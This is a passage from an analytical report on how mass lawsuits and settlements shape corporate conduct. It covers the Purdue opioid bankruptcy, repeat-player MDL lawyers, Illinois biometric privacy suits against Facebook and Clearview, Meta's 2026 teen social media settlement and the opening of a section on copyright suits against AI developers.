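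These disagreements gave the local governments much of their bargaining power. A company facing thousands of suits under dozens of state laws could not count on winning in every state, and might prefer to pay a settlement rather than risk losing. The plaintiffs had the same reason to settle, since one bad ruling could end their claims in an entire state. Later plaintiffs gained less from the settlements, which set no precedent.

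### Purdue and its owners

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The Sackler family, which owned the company, had taken about $11 billion out of it over roughly the previous decade. That left Purdue judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages, so the unpayable part did not deter it.

Under the plan Purdue proposed in 2021, the Sacklers would have paid $4.325 billion. In return, the bankruptcy court would have ended all claims against them related to Purdue's opioids, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against someone who isn't bankrupt unless the people who hold those claims consent.

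The replacement plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers are to pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, as part of a $7.4 billion settlement. Creditors who accepted a smaller payment could refuse to release the family from liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* explains, and more than 99% of those who voted supported the plan. Anyone who withheld a release can now sue the family, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026). The ruling's main effect was to restore each claimant's right to refuse a release. It affected the family's payment less than the two figures suggest, because the Sacklers had already raised their offer to as much as $6 billion during the appeals.

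Purdue's business now belongs to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which will also develop treatments for addiction and overdose. The Sackler family has no role in it. HMP Global Learning Network's *Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy Plan Approved* reports that the bans on marketing opioids, lobbying and sales-based bonuses continue, and that a court-appointed monitor checks the company's operations. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents. These will join other opioid companies' files in a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026).

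### The lawyers who lead the cases

Each plaintiff in an ordinary MDL also has a formal right to refuse a settlement, but the lawyers who negotiate it can make refusal very unattractive. In *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, Burch and Williams (2017) studied who these lawyers are and what they agree to. They collected the court orders appointing lead lawyers in 73 proceedings over products and sales practices. These proceedings were all pending in May 2013 and together contained about 312,000 cases.

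Lawyers who led more than one of these proceedings held 63% of the 1,221 leadership positions on the plaintiffs' side, and 50 lawyers held 30%. These figures are inflated because one judge appointed the same 62 lawyers to four related proceedings over pelvic mesh implants. Counting those four as one, repeat players still held 55% of the positions. On the defence side, repeat firms held 82%. Joe Rice, a leader in both the asbestos proceeding and the one over BP's 2010 oil spill, had also negotiated for states in the tobacco cases and later helped lead the opioid MDL.

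Burch and Williams then read the 13 settlements they could obtain that were not class actions. All contained terms to help the defendant end the litigation. The most common term let the company withdraw if too few plaintiffs accepted. Merck could cancel its settlement over the painkiller Vioxx if fewer than 85% accepted, and its settlement over the bone drug Fosamax if even one refused. Some settlements required lawyers who enrolled one client to recommend the deal to all their other clients, and to stop representing anyone who turned it down. A client who wanted a trial might therefore have to find a new lawyer.

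Nearly all the settlements also included terms that increased the lead lawyers' fees, and the lawyers often negotiated part of those fees with the defendant. Normally a lawyer earns more only by winning more for the client, but a defendant that helps set the fee can offer the lawyer a higher fee in exchange for a cheaper settlement.

The earliest example, from 2004, concerned the heartburn drug Propulsid. Of 4,245 plaintiffs in the first settlement, 32 qualified for payment and received about $3.7 million in total. The court awarded the lead lawyers $22.5 million, a fee based on the money Johnson & Johnson had deposited rather than the amount the plaintiffs received. About $40 million went back to the company. The lead lawyers predicted that the deal would become a template, and the later settlements copied many of its terms.

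A panel of doctors reviewed the claims, so few plaintiffs may have qualified because few had strong claims. But weak claims don't explain why the fee depended on money most plaintiffs never received. Burch and Williams accept that they can't tell whether repeat players get better or worse results for clients, because there is almost nothing to compare the settlements with. Another 21 proceedings had ended in confidential deals they could not read.

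Judges also encourage these deals. Gluck and Burch (2021) argue in *MDL Revolution* that judges in these proceedings put reaching a national settlement ahead of state law, transparency and the chance of appeal.

Bradt and Rave defend repeat players, arguing that defendants will pay extra to end a whole litigation, so plaintiffs gain from staying united. If rival lawyers undercut each other or keep their clients out of the deal, every plaintiff's claim may be worth less. On this view, the walk-away terms that pressure individual clients also increase the group's settlement. Experienced firms can also pay for scientific evidence and know what similar claims have settled for. These advantages help plaintiffs get more money, but a larger settlement doesn't necessarily make the product safer.

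### Why money can displace conduct terms

Suppose a company is willing to spend a total of T to end a litigation and doesn't care how much of it goes on payments and how much on changing its product. If the change costs C and the lawyers take a share f of the payments, then

lawyers' fee = f × (T − C)

If a settlement is worth $1 billion in total (T) and the lawyers receive 10% of the cash (f), they earn $100 million when it is paid entirely in cash. If $200 million goes toward a safer design instead, the lawyers earn $80 million, even if the design would prevent $600 million of injuries. Their clients have a similar incentive, because they are already injured and would rather have the money. The safer design would protect future customers, who have no lawyer in the negotiations.

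A lawyer who expects to negotiate many more settlements has further reasons to take the cash. The money pays for the next case, and judges choosing lead lawyers look for people who cooperate and can finance the work. Holding out for conduct terms delays payment and risks giving the lawyer a reputation for blocking deals. These reasons are inferred from how such lawyers earn their living, because the terms Burch and Williams compared were about closure and fees. A judge can weaken the incentive to settle for cash by awarding fees for conduct terms too, though their value is harder to measure.

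The opioid settlements contain detailed conduct terms even though specialist firms helped negotiate them. State attorneys general also negotiated the settlements, and their residents included people who might be prescribed opioids in the future.

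## 2008 to 2026: lawsuits over face recognition

Smokers and asbestos workers had to prove that a product had made them ill. In Illinois, people can sue a company that scans their face or fingerprint without permission, even if the scan did them no measurable harm. State law fixes the sum each person can win, so a company's potential liability grows with its number of users.

### The Illinois law

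Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, face or hand. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. It may not sell the data. The legislators reasoned that people can't change their bodies the way they can change a stolen social security number. The law exempts government agencies and contractors working for state or local government.

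Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, people can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. They can also ask for lawyers' fees and an injunction. Copyright law has fixed damages too. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to prove any further harm, because collecting biometric data without consent is itself an injury.

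The most a company could owe is

D = N × v × d

where N is the number of people, v is the number of violations per person and d is the sum for each violation. Courthouse News put the number of Illinois Facebook users who might have a claim at 7 million. At one violation each, Facebook's exposure was $7 billion if it had been negligent and $35 billion if it had been reckless. Its entire profit in 2020 was about $29 billion. Some estimates of the exposure reached $47 billion.

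BIPA in effect replaces the harm H in the earlier formula for precautions, B < q × H, with D, which can be far larger. If Facebook expected to pay only 2% of $35 billion, that would still be $700 million, enough to justify a lot of spending on consent forms. The law can therefore change conduct even when plaintiffs settle for a tiny fraction of what they could claim. But because D has no fixed relation to the harm, the law can also lead a company to drop a feature that does more good than harm.

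### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook began mapping users' faces in 2011 to suggest whom to tag in photos. Illinois users sued in 2015. Facebook argued that California law applied and that nobody had suffered a real injury, but lost on both points. In 2019 it made face recognition opt-in, partly in response to the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021). In January 2020 it agreed to pay $550 million.

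Judge James Donato refused to approve the $550 million deal, objecting to its "98.75 percent discount" (Biometric Update, *Judge rejects "98.75 percent discount" of $550M settlement*). He also doubted that it would require Facebook to make any meaningful changes. The parties then raised the amount to $650 million and clarified the terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), Facebook would turn face recognition off by default and delete the face templates (numerical descriptions of faces) of Illinois class members who didn't expressly consent to keeping them. A Facebook manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

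About 22% of the class claimed a share, compared with 4% to 9% in a typical consumer case, and each claimant was due at least $345. The lead lawyers included Edelson PC, which specialises in privacy cases. IAPP's *Facebook's $650M BIPA settlement a make-or-break moment* reported that the firm's founder, Jay Edelson, called the settlement "a make-or-break moment for the privacy bar". The experienced lawyers won the money, but their first deal had weak conduct terms, which they improved only after a judge objected.

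Facebook could still offer face recognition to anyone who agreed to it, and more than a third of its daily users had agreed. In November 2021, eight months after Donato's final approval, it announced that it would shut the system down anyway and delete more than a billion templates.

In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021), Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, attributed the shutdown to "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention lawsuits. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* (2021) noted the Illinois case but also a wider public backlash, which had already led Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. The lawsuit probably contributed to the shutdown, since it had just cost Facebook $650 million and other states could sue, but no court had required Facebook to shut the system down. The evidence that the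 lawsuit caused the earlier switch to opt-in is much stronger.

The shutdown made Facebook's photo descriptions less useful to blind users. The software could no longer name people in photos, which it had been able to do for about 4% of them.

Facebook deleted the templates but kept DeepFace, the model behind the system, according to a comment by the researcher Kate Crawford quoted in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021). Pesenti had also left room for narrower uses, such as helping people get back into locked accounts. In October 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced trials of face recognition for that purpose and to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. Reuters reported that the celebrity trial would leave out Illinois and Texas, among other places. Meta was willing to use the technology again, but not at first in the two states where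 it had paid the most, which is better evidence of the biometric laws' influence than anything in the 2021 announcement.

### Clearview

Clearview AI copies photos from public websites and lets its customers search them for a face. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, sued it under BIPA. In their 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to give private businesses or individuals access to its database unless it complied with BIPA. Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview could still work with federal agencies and with local police outside Illinois.

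Clearview's private customers had included companies that wanted to identify people in security camera footage. By the time of the ACLU settlement, if not earlier, it served only government agencies and their contractors. Its database kept growing, from about three billion images in 2020 to more than 60 billion in 2025, a figure from the National Law Review. The ACLU changed who could search the database, but most of the people in it had no say over being included.

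A separate class action sought money for people across the country, but a mediator found that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore settled for the value of a 23% stake in the company, to be paid if it went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview was valued at $225 million, which made the stake worth about $52 million.

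Two members of the class, including Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, objected that this tied the victims' payment to the growth of the business they were suing. The tobacco settlement drew similar criticism because states needed people to keep buying cigarettes.

The stake also does nothing to discourage the practice. Clearview's other owners lose money because they keep only 77% of the company's value, but whatever makes the company most valuable still makes them the most money.

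In July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the settlement for a different reason. The deal would have given Illinois residents ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody had negotiated separately for the one-share group. Judge Hamilton's opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), also called it a potential "red flag" that all eight original class representatives had refused the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

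The court did not object in principle to the stake or to the lack of an injunction. Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, and a trial might have used up its assets before it paid anyone. The parties could therefore reach a similar deal again.

Clearview, like Purdue, was close to judgment-proof, but a court order to stop selling to private customers works even against a company with no cash. The ACLU could concentrate on winning such an order because it did not need to recover money for millions of people.

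### Texas

Texas passed its own biometric law in 2009. It allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (Insurance Journal, 2024), but only the state attorney general can sue. Texas sued Meta over photo tagging in February 2022, three months after the company announced the shutdown. The state also alleged that Meta was still scanning faces in Instagram photos (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Meta settles Texas biometric data lawsuit for $1.4 billion*).

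Meta settled in 2024, shortly before trial. It agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement*. Two private law firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, worked on the case for the state. The main term governing Meta's conduct requires it to notify the attorney general of activities that may fall under the biometric law, so that the two sides can try to resolve any objection. According to Texas Public Radio (2024), Meta's spokesperson said the company looked forward to investing more in Texas, perhaps in data centers.

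Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face recognition, location tracking and private browsing. Google said that it had long since changed the policies at issue and that the settlement required no new changes to its products.

State attorneys general negotiated detailed conduct terms with the opioid companies. Texas got much weaker terms from Meta and Google, along with more than $2.7 billion in payments, partly because Meta had already dropped its face recognition feature. The payments may still deter companies from launching new face-scanning products in Texas, which would fit Meta's decision to exclude the state from its test of face recognition with celebrities.

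### Counting scans or people

BIPA did not make clear whether a company that scans the same finger every day commits one violation or hundreds. The hamburger chain White Castle required workers to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs or use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that every scan is a separate violation.

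White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, which is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 360 scans at $5,000 each. The dissenting judges argued that a company can obtain a fingerprint only once, since later scans just compare the finger with the copy it already has. The majority replied that if only the first scan counts, a company that has broken the law has little reason to stop. It added that judges could award less than the maximum and suggested that the legislature look at the issue.

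A federal judge used that discretion in the first BIPA case to reach trial, against the railway BNSF. The judge upheld the verdict but set aside $228 million in damages and ordered a new trial on the amount, as IAPP's *Illinois federal judge overturns $228M damages award in first BIPA case* reported.

Technology companies had already lobbied the legislature for an exemption and failed, according to Fortune (2020). In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. This limit is much milder than the legal protection Congress gave the gun industry, because people can still sue. But it would reduce White Castle's maximum liability for collecting fingerprints from $17 billion to $47.5 million, or $5,000 for each of 9,500 people.

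In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). State appeals courts could still disagree. Lawyers expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

Plaintiffs filed nearly 2,000 BIPA suits between 2017 and early 2023, according to a Reuters count quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023). Sidley, a law firm that advises companies, wrote in April 2026 that plaintiffs were still filing them frequently. The amendment hasn't ended the litigation, though the number of suits may have fallen.

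The amendment matters most to employers that scan a few thousand workers every day. The $35 billion estimate for Facebook already assumed one violation per person, so the amendment would not have reduced it. A company with millions of users could still face an enormous bill.

### Keeping the data on the phone

Three of Facebook's rivals also settled BIPA class actions, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Those sums don't show whether the companies changed their products. Apple kept a similar feature and continued to fight in court.

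Apple faces an Illinois lawsuit over its Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. Up to 6.5 million people in the state could seek $5,000 each, or $32.5 billion in total, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). Apple says it can't access the face data and doesn't know who appears in an album. The plaintiffs say that since 2017 the data has also been stored on Apple's servers when users sync their photos through iCloud. *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial.

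In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that BIPA does not cover biometric data that stays on a user's own device, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA does not reach biometric data that remains* (2026). Companies can therefore offer face recognition in Illinois without asking for BIPA consent if they never receive the data, which gives them a strong financial reason to design products that way. This design protects users because a company can't sell or leak a faceprint it doesn't have. It does less to protect the friends and strangers in a user's photos, whose faces the phone can still scan without asking them.

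## 2021 to 2026: lawsuits over harm to young users of social media

Parents who believed that social media had harmed their children had no specific right to sue like the one Illinois gave people over face scans. They also faced Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a teenager developed an eating disorder after watching strangers' videos, the family could usually sue the strangers but not the platform.

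Plaintiffs' lawyers got past this by suing over how the apps worked instead of what people posted on them.

### Suing over the design

The case that made these lawsuits viable concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The parents of two of them sued Snap, the app's owner, arguing that it knew many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100 miles per hour.

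In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing it as the designer of a dangerous product and it could have made the product safer without monitoring or changing anything its users posted. Snap removed its speed filter about six weeks later, saying that hardly anyone used it. The lawsuit probably contributed to that decision, but a company can easily give up a feature that few people use.

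Later that year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Families and school districts then filed thousands of suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Most of the federal cases went into an MDL before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. The California state cases went into a JCCP, the state's equivalent of an MDL, before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

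In autumn 2023 both judges let the main negligence claims proceed. Kuhl reasoned that features such as endless scrolling could harm a child regardless of what the posts contained. Gonzalez Rogers assessed each alleged defect separately and found that Section 230 barred many of the design claims.

| Design claims she allowed | Design claims she found barred |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | No default limit on time spent |
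| Weak parental controls | No block at night or during school hours |
| No option for users to limit their own time | A feed with no end |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Algorithms that recommend posts to keep people watching |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Timing notifications about other users' posts to draw people back |

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects, "effectively gutting Section 230". The objection is strong for feeds and recommendations, because they arrange other people's posts, and an endless feed keeps users awake only if the posts interest them. It is much weaker for age checks or Snapchat's speed filter, which was dangerous regardless of what anyone posted.

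State attorneys general could also avoid the statute by accusing Meta of misleading the public about safety, because a company's own statements are not content supplied by others. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which federal law forbids. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the states' claims to trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. She found real disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13.

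### The 2026 verdicts

By then a jury had already decided a bellwether case in Los Angeles. A young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. The jurors did not believe Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

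The trial court refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeal court could still decide that Section 230 should have stopped the case. Techdirt argues that experts reject the verdict's scientific premise, and one jury's view of one plaintiff can't settle what social media does to teenagers in general.

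Meta's $4.2 million share of the verdict equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Education Week (2026). The verdict mattered because of the other cases still pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion.

All four companies avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles by settling. YouTube and then TikTok settled before a trial planned for July (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). Jury selection against Meta and Snap did not begin until October 28. Meta settled two days later (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on November 2 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The tobacco companies had fought every case to discourage new claims, but the social media companies already faced thousands, so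 settling was less risky for them and another verdict could do more damage.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta separately, in state court. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and the penalty was $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to change its products. The order included limits on Meta's AI chatbots, so a lawsuit over social media has already produced rules for an AI product.

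The two sums total $942 million, in a state with about 0.6% of the American population. At the same rate per person, the total for the whole country would be about $150 billion. State laws and juries differ too much to treat this as a forecast, but Meta's lawyers had reason to make a similar calculation because four more states were about to take the company to trial.

### What Meta agreed to

The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. She told the parties she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak", the Daily Journal reported.

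Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and as much as $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar obligations. The main limits on teenagers' use also depend on those rivals.

| | At first | If rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | One hour |
| How long the daily limit lasts | Five years | Ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

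These limits apply by default to users under 18, and only a parent can lift them. Direct messages are exempt, so a teenager who has reached the limit can still talk to friends. Meta must also:

- stop most notifications overnight and during school hours
- interrupt teenagers with a prompt after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day
- hide the number of likes, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
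- let teenagers choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours
- tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, to a set standard of accuracy, within a year.

Most of these duties last ten years. The judgment also bars Meta from misleading people about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General, so a false claim about them would now violate a court order.

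An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can examine raw data, systems and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

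Only the participating governments can enforce the judgment. JURIST explains that a parent whose child gets past the limit can't sue Meta for violating the judgment and has to persuade an attorney general to act. Attorneys general may be busy with other cases, and many of the people who negotiated the deal will have left office before it ends. But the officials who will enforce it are repeat players, so unlike a parent, they can use one company's audit when they negotiate with the next.

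Three states stayed out of the multistate agreement. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, though Meta counts it among the participating states in its announcement. Florida is still suing and accused the others of settling for "peanuts", according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). New Mexico kept its judgment and then won another, for $25 billion, over Meta's statements about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Most of the states that settled had given up their own claims over that scandal for a combined $459 million. Meta may still get the $25 billion reduced, but the comparison suggests that the states settled those claims for too little.

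### Paying to bind competitors

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argued that strict limits on one app would achieve little because teenagers "simply move to another", and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The argument is self-interested, since Meta would lose the teenagers who moved, but it is also reasonable.

The tobacco settlement dealt with the same problem by having states pass laws against cheaper rivals. Meta instead offered the states about $5 billion more if its competitors accept equivalent limits and comparable payments. Its announcement lists YouTube and TikTok as the competitors that must accept, while the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) adds Snapchat. Keller calls the offer a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and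 could find no precedent for it.

The offer could spread safer design across the industry, which damages paid by one company rarely do. It also gives attorneys general a financial reason to insist on Meta's version of safety, even if another design would protect children better. A smaller company might struggle much more than Meta to afford the payments. Children also have to wait for the stricter limits, which start only if rivals that were not part of the case are bound.

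Gonzalez Rogers doubted this would happen. The parties told her that states were already suing the other companies or considering laws with similar requirements. Legal experts also thought the deal put rivals under pressure (Bell, 2026, *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*).

So far only TikTok has agreed to similar restrictions, and only for teenagers in Alabama. In September 2026, just before a trial, it settled with the state and accepted a two-hour limit and a midnight-to-6am block (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Keller found that some of the wording was identical to Meta's but that the commitments were weaker overall. This single-state deal falls far short of the national obligations that would trigger Meta's extra payments.

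TikTok also copied the idea of a conditional payment, but used it to encourage other states to settle. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama's officials therefore have a reason to recommend the deal to other states, much as some mass tort settlements required lawyers to recommend a deal to all their clients. Meta's clause instead pays a state more when another company accepts strict terms.

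YouTube and Snap have settled individual cases, but neither had accepted limits like Meta's by early December 2026.

### How much the money matters

If Meta pays the maximum of $17.1 billion, it will pay an average of $1.71 billion a year, about 0.85% of its 2025 revenue. The full amount equals about 31 days of that revenue. If Meta pays only the guaranteed $12.1 billion, the annual average is about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue.

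Spreading the payments over ten years makes them cheaper still. Including Texas, Meta counts about $12.7 billion as certain, but it expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion. The delay probably explains most of the difference. At 5% interest, ten equal annual payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today.

Like the opioid payments, the sum does not depend on future sales, so it gives Meta no reason to make its apps less absorbing. Without the design terms, Meta could keep its apps as they are by paying a sum it could easily afford.

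### Why Meta accepted design terms

Meta had good reasons to end the trial. The four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, as well as changes to the platforms, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Meta had claimed it could owe $1.4 trillion, about seven times its annual revenue. That was never a realistic forecast, because no company could pay it. But even a 6% chance of losing $200 billion would mean an expected loss as large as the guaranteed payments to all 51 attorneys general.

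The trial was also going badly for Meta in public. Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta, testified that the company's own studies had found far more harm to young users than it admitted. The states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and settled with the company the next day. PBS reported that Zuckerberg was among those still expected to testify. The Los Angeles jury had not believed him. The settlement does not release the claims of individuals and school districts with pending cases, and any testimony could help them.

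These pressures explain why Meta paid, but not why it agreed to restrict its products. In 2024 it had settled with Texas over face recognition for $1.4 billion, with almost no new restrictions. It probably accepted restrictions this time because the states had sued for design changes and a court might have ordered them. A New Mexico judge had imposed some earlier the same month. By settling, Meta could help write the rules, keep them similar across almost the whole country and include the clause about its rivals. As in other mass torts, the private plaintiffs who settled in Los Angeles had little reason to ask for design changes.

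New laws were also a threat. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, told Bansal and Hendrix that the evidence at trial and a bill in California had persuaded Zuckerberg to settle. Steyer wanted the bill to pass, so he had reason to stress its influence. But a company does give up less by agreeing early to regulation if it expects to be regulated anyway.

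Meta has also agreed to two measures that a trial might not have produced: default time limits and night blocks. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers had found that Section 230 barred the private plaintiffs' design claims over both. The states might still have won these measures at trial, because their claims rested partly on other laws.

This worries Keller, who argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech rules out many of the laws states want to pass, and that settlements let officials get the same results by agreement. Teenagers lose access to information for part of the day, and neither they nor their parents took part in the negotiations. The main limits are milder than a ban because parents can lift them. But Keller thinks both settlements could still face major First Amendment litigation, and a successful challenge could undo the terms and leave Meta's payments as the only result.

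### Were the earlier protections for show?

Meta describes the settlement as the next step in a long effort to protect teenagers. In 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and restricted who could contact them. Several of the settlement's terms only require Meta to keep these protections, so they change nothing immediately, but Meta can no longer drop the protections when it likes.

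Meta's critics think many of its earlier features were mainly for show. One of them, "Take a Break", nudged teenagers to close Instagram. The states accused Mosseri of promoting it in public even though few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). If the states are right, the feature resembles the anti-discrimination policies that some employers adopted mainly for show.

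The evidence about "Take a Break" also helps predict which of the new terms will work. Teenagers who ignored an optional nudge may also ignore a "productive pause" after 15 minutes. Few may choose the non-personalised feed or turn off autoplay, since both take effort and make the app less entertaining. But the two-hour limit and the night block apply unless a parent acts, so if the settlement changes how much time teenagers spend on Instagram, it will probably be through these two defaults.

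Even these controls have weaknesses. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round them, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. Meta says it will count time across a teenager's accounts when it detects more than one, so the limit depends on that detection. A 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult has no limit. Endless scrolling, which was central to the private lawsuits, remains. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law also sues chatbot companies such as OpenAI, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too heavily on parents and that Meta should have had to redesign the product.

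Nobody can test these predictions yet. PPC Land reported that Meta had six months from late August to make most of the product changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027.

The auditor should then be able to compare teenagers' time on the apps with their earlier use and look for second accounts. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on safety at technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will have to keep the full audit reports confidential. The public will get summaries, so parents and the lawyers for the remaining plaintiffs will have much less evidence than the attorneys general about whether the limits work.

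## 2022 to 2026: copyright lawsuits against AI developers

Many of the copyright owners now suing AI developers would accept money alone, unlike the states that sued Meta, which also wanted changes to its apps. The copyright suits are therefore the main test of whether litigation against AI developers ends with the developers paying for licenses.

Developers train their models on huge collections of text, music and images, much of it copyrighted, and at first they rarely asked permission. Programmers brought one of the earliest suits in November 2022, over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them about copyright. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported that plaintiffs filed eight more copyright suits that month.

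### Payment, control or a precedent

News publishers mostly want payment, even when their complaints demand other remedies. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. In May 2025, the *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks which news publishers are suing AI companies and which are signing licences with them.

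Record labels also want control, because a program that generates songs competes with their recordings. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the image-generator company Stability AI in both the United States and Britain. Writers' groups disagree with each other. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, but *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that another group, the Authors Alliance, has filed a brief on OpenAI's side.

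All the plaintiffs would benefit from a precedent that developers need a licence to train on their work, because licences would then be worth much more. Their lawyers are also repeat players. Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey won the $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, and a partner said in Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic* that "this is just the start". Both firms also represent authors suing OpenAI, and Susman Godfrey represents the *Times* too.

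### Fair use

American law allows some copying without permission under a defence called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair. In 2015, for example, an appeals court let Google scan millions of books to build a search tool that displayed only short extracts.

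The effect on the market is the hardest factor to apply to AI. A chatbot could harm an author by reproducing their book, but developers try to prevent that. It could also help people produce thousands of competing books, a harm known as market dilution. Authors also say they lose the fee that developers should have paid for a training licence. This argument is circular, because developers owe a fee only if training without permission is illegal, which is what the court has to decide.

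### Two judges disagree

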